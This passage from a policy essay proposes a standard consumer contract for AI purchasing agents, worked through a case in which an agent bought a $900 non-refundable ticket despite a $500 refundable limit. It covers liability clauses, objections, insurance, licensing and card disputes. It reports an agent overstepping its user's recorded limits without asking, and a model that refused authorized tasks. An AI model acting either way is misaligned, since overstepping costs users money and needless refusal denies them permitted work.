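| 8. No indemnity | Consumers don't cover the provider's losses from other people's claims, except for fraud or deliberate misuse | Pandit and colleagues |

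Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes three roles a provider could take: a fiduciary that owes the user loyalty, a technology company that leaves all the risk with the user, and a contractor whose duties depend on the agreement. The standard form contract would make the provider a contractor. Users would have less protection than under a fiduciary, but the provider's promises would be easier to enforce.

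Clause 7 bases the minimum cap on the amount the agent was technically able to pay rather than on the user's own spending limit. In the flight case, a cap based on the user's $500 limit would leave the buyer $400 short because the agent broke that limit. Under Clause 7, a provider whose system blocked payments above $500 would never owe more than $500 for the ticket.

Clause 8 should be the easiest for providers to accept, since OpenAI and Google already ask only businesses for an indemnity.

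### The $900 ticket under the form

In the original case, the user typed "refundable, under $500" and the agent spent $900 on a non-refundable ticket without asking. Under the proposed terms, the provider would have to refund the $900, and the user would give up the ticket. Under current US terms, the user could recover at most $120 or $240, depending on the provider.

A user who wants to take the flight anyway should get less. If the agent overlooked a refundable ticket for $480, the user can claim the $420 difference. If no ticket matched the instructions, the user can return the ticket for a full refund or keep it at $900. Otherwise, people could ask for impossibly cheap flights, keep whatever the agent bought and make the provider pay the difference.

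Suppose instead that the agent showed the mismatch on a clear screen and the user clicked "approve". The user then bears the loss under clause 6. This is the harshest result under the form, given how many dangerous commands people approved in Anthropic's experiment. Because the software can detect that $900 exceeds the $500 limit, it could block the payment until the user typed in a new limit, which would be much better evidence of consent than a click.

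Suppose the user asked for a flight under $1,000 but didn't say it had to be refundable. The agent buys a $900 non-refundable ticket, and the user later has to cancel. If the screen showed "$900, non-refundable", the user bears the loss, because the agent followed the instruction and disclosed the condition. If the screen showed only the price, the provider pays even though the user forgot to mention refunds, because the provider could have prevented the mistake by adding one word.

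A misleading seller complicates the case further. Suppose a travel site advertises a refundable ticket for $480, then charges $900 for one that isn't refundable. The provider refunds the user and tries to recover the money from the site. If it can't, it is fair for the provider to bear the loss, because it could have blocked any charge above $500.

If the site charged the advertised $480 but lied about refunds, the provider might have had no way to know. The form still requires the provider to pay first, because the user can't tell whether the page was false or the agent misread it. The provider has the record of what the page displayed and can stop its agent from using that site again.

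| What happened | Who pays | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ignored typed limits and didn't ask | Provider | 5 |
| User approved a clearly displayed mismatch | User | 6 |
| User never said "refundable", and the screen showed the condition | User | 6 |
| User never said "refundable", and the screen left the condition out | Provider | 5, because the agent broke clause 2 |
| Seller's page misled the agent | Provider first, then the seller if the provider can recover the money | 5 |

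The form can't guarantee the last step, because it binds only the provider and the user. The other contracts behind a purchase may also conflict. For example, FBT Gibbons notes that the payment company may classify the transaction differently from the shop. The provider would have to resolve these conflicts after paying the refund. That would be expensive, but unlike the user, the provider has lawyers and can negotiate with sellers in advance.

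### Objections and possible changes

People will disagree about what the user meant, and no record can settle whether a hotel was "somewhere nice near the beach". The form reduces this problem by allowing refunds only for breaches of recorded limits and for missing confirmations. A user who approved a hotel's price and location but was disappointed by it would have no claim.

For the harder cases that would remain, Yao suggests that courts use the log to determine whether the harmful step served the user's goal, whether it fell within the agent's permissions, and whether it was risky enough to need confirmation. The form would require a provider to answer the same questions before refusing a refund, which would give it a reason to ask users for precise limits at the start.

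Some of the clauses would soon become outdated. A $100 threshold may be too low for someone who buys airline tickets every week, and a confirmation screen may become pointless if agents make fewer mistakes than the people checking them. *Delegation Rights* recommends regular reviews of standards, with faster changes after serious failures. Another solution is to mandate the result and leave the wording and design to the provider. The law could require refunds for purchases outside the user's limits unless the provider had shown the user a clear warning.

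That version would keep clauses 3, 5, 7 and 8 compulsory and turn clause 2 into a defence that providers could choose to rely on. Contracts would lose the shared wording of a prescribed text, though a short compulsory notice on the complaints page could make up for most of that.

The objection about small providers is more serious. A start-up that handles 100,000 bookings a year can't afford the $2 million software fix, and at a 1% error rate refunds would cost it $900,000 a year. A confirmation screen that caught 90% of errors would cut this to $90,000, or 90 cents a booking, but the tests of human oversight give little reason to expect that. If the screen caught only half, refunds would cost $4.50 a booking. Start-ups might avoid this by buying a checking service from a payment company, which could spread the development cost over many customers.

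The European Law Institute's idea of scaling obligations to a company's size suits some clauses better than others. A small provider could keep simpler logs or report its error rates less often. But if it also owed smaller refunds, users would have less protection when dealing with companies they knew little about.

Volunteers who publish free software need a clearer exemption. The AI LEAD Act defines a developer as anyone who designs or codes an AI system for others to use, and the definition makes no exception for people who give their work away. Open-source licences normally disclaim all liability, and the bill might make those disclaimers unenforceable. The standard form should apply only to companies that run an agent for consumers or charge for one. Someone who downloads an agent and runs it on their own computer would then have no provider to claim from. Any company that helps them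 connect a bank card to the agent should tell them so.

Providers might respond to mandated terms by removing features. Removing flight booking, for example, might be a good outcome if refunds cost more than customers would pay for the service, but users who underestimate the error rate could also reject a price that was worth paying. Anthropic's milder UK terms suggest that moderate protection doesn't drive providers away. Excessive caution by agents may be a more common problem than withdrawal. Greenwood's model sometimes refused authorized tasks after he told it about its duties.

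A standard form could also make people trust agents too much. It would not help a user whose agent stayed within the $500 limit but paid $480 when an identical ticket cost $420, or retrieve private information that an agent had sent to the wrong person. The AI AGENT Act's register could add to this misplaced trust. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) describes it as a list of "trusted" agents, which people may take to mean that the government has checked the agents' work.

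The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* page describes plans for a neutral service that rates what agents can do and which duties they meet. Such ratings would be more informative than a label, especially if they included each provider's record of wrong purchases and refunds.

### Insurance, lawsuits, licences and card disputes

Insurance could make the form affordable for small companies. Suppose the start-up has reduced its ordinary refunds to $90,000 a year, and a faulty update then produces 500 useless tickets. It would owe another $450,000, equal to five years of ordinary refunds. If that happened once every ten years, insuring against it would cost $45,000 a year, or 45 cents a booking, plus the insurer's margin.

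Yao reports that insurers have begun to sell liability cover for AI, including a product for small businesses introduced in March, and suggests lower premiums for agents that keep good logs and ask before risky actions. An insurer would then have a reason to examine error records that users never see. But it may struggle to price cover for a new model, and one widely used model could cause losses for many of the insurer's customers at once. Insurance also works only if someone is liable, and a provider that owes at most $240 has little reason to buy cover for $900 tickets.

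Ordinary lawsuits let courts consider unusual facts. A judge could decide how much of the Davos sponsorship was the user's fault, which no standard form could settle in advance. But tort law suits the flight buyer poorly. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract, and a $900 claim is too small to cover the fees of a lawyer and an expert. The AI LEAD Act would remove part of these obstacles by covering financial injury and legal fees. Yao accepts that strict liability serves victims better where evidence is unavailable, and that some defendants won't have the money to pay.

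Licensing could prevent some losses rather than compensate for them afterwards. *Delegation Rights* proposes a system in which certified agents would gain protected access to platforms. Permission would depend on the task, so an agent approved to compare fares would not automatically be allowed to buy a ticket.

The paper considers three possible certifiers. Platforms know their own systems best but may want to exclude competitors. A government agency would be more neutral but might be too slow. Independent auditors under public supervision would need rules to limit industry influence. A licence that takes months could be out of date before the agent reaches users, and licensing wouldn't provide compensation when a licensed agent bought the wrong ticket.

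A dispute scheme like those for bank cards would fit the flight case best. The payment company would store a signed record of the user's $500 limit. When the user complained about the $900 charge, the card issuer could compare the two figures, credit the user's account and collect the money from the AI provider, without anyone having to establish why the agent went wrong. The airline would keep its payment, because it sold an ordinary ticket in good faith.

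Card networks would have to change their rules to let card issuers recover disputed payments from AI providers. Merchants now usually bear disputed charges, and an AI provider may have no contract that lets the issuer collect from it. The networks could require such a contract before allowing an agent to make payments. But they are private companies and could later weaken the scheme, so users would be safer if the law fixed the refund right and left the networks to run the process. The scheme would not cover losses that don't involve a card payment, such as deleted files or a sponsorship agreement that an agent accepts by email.
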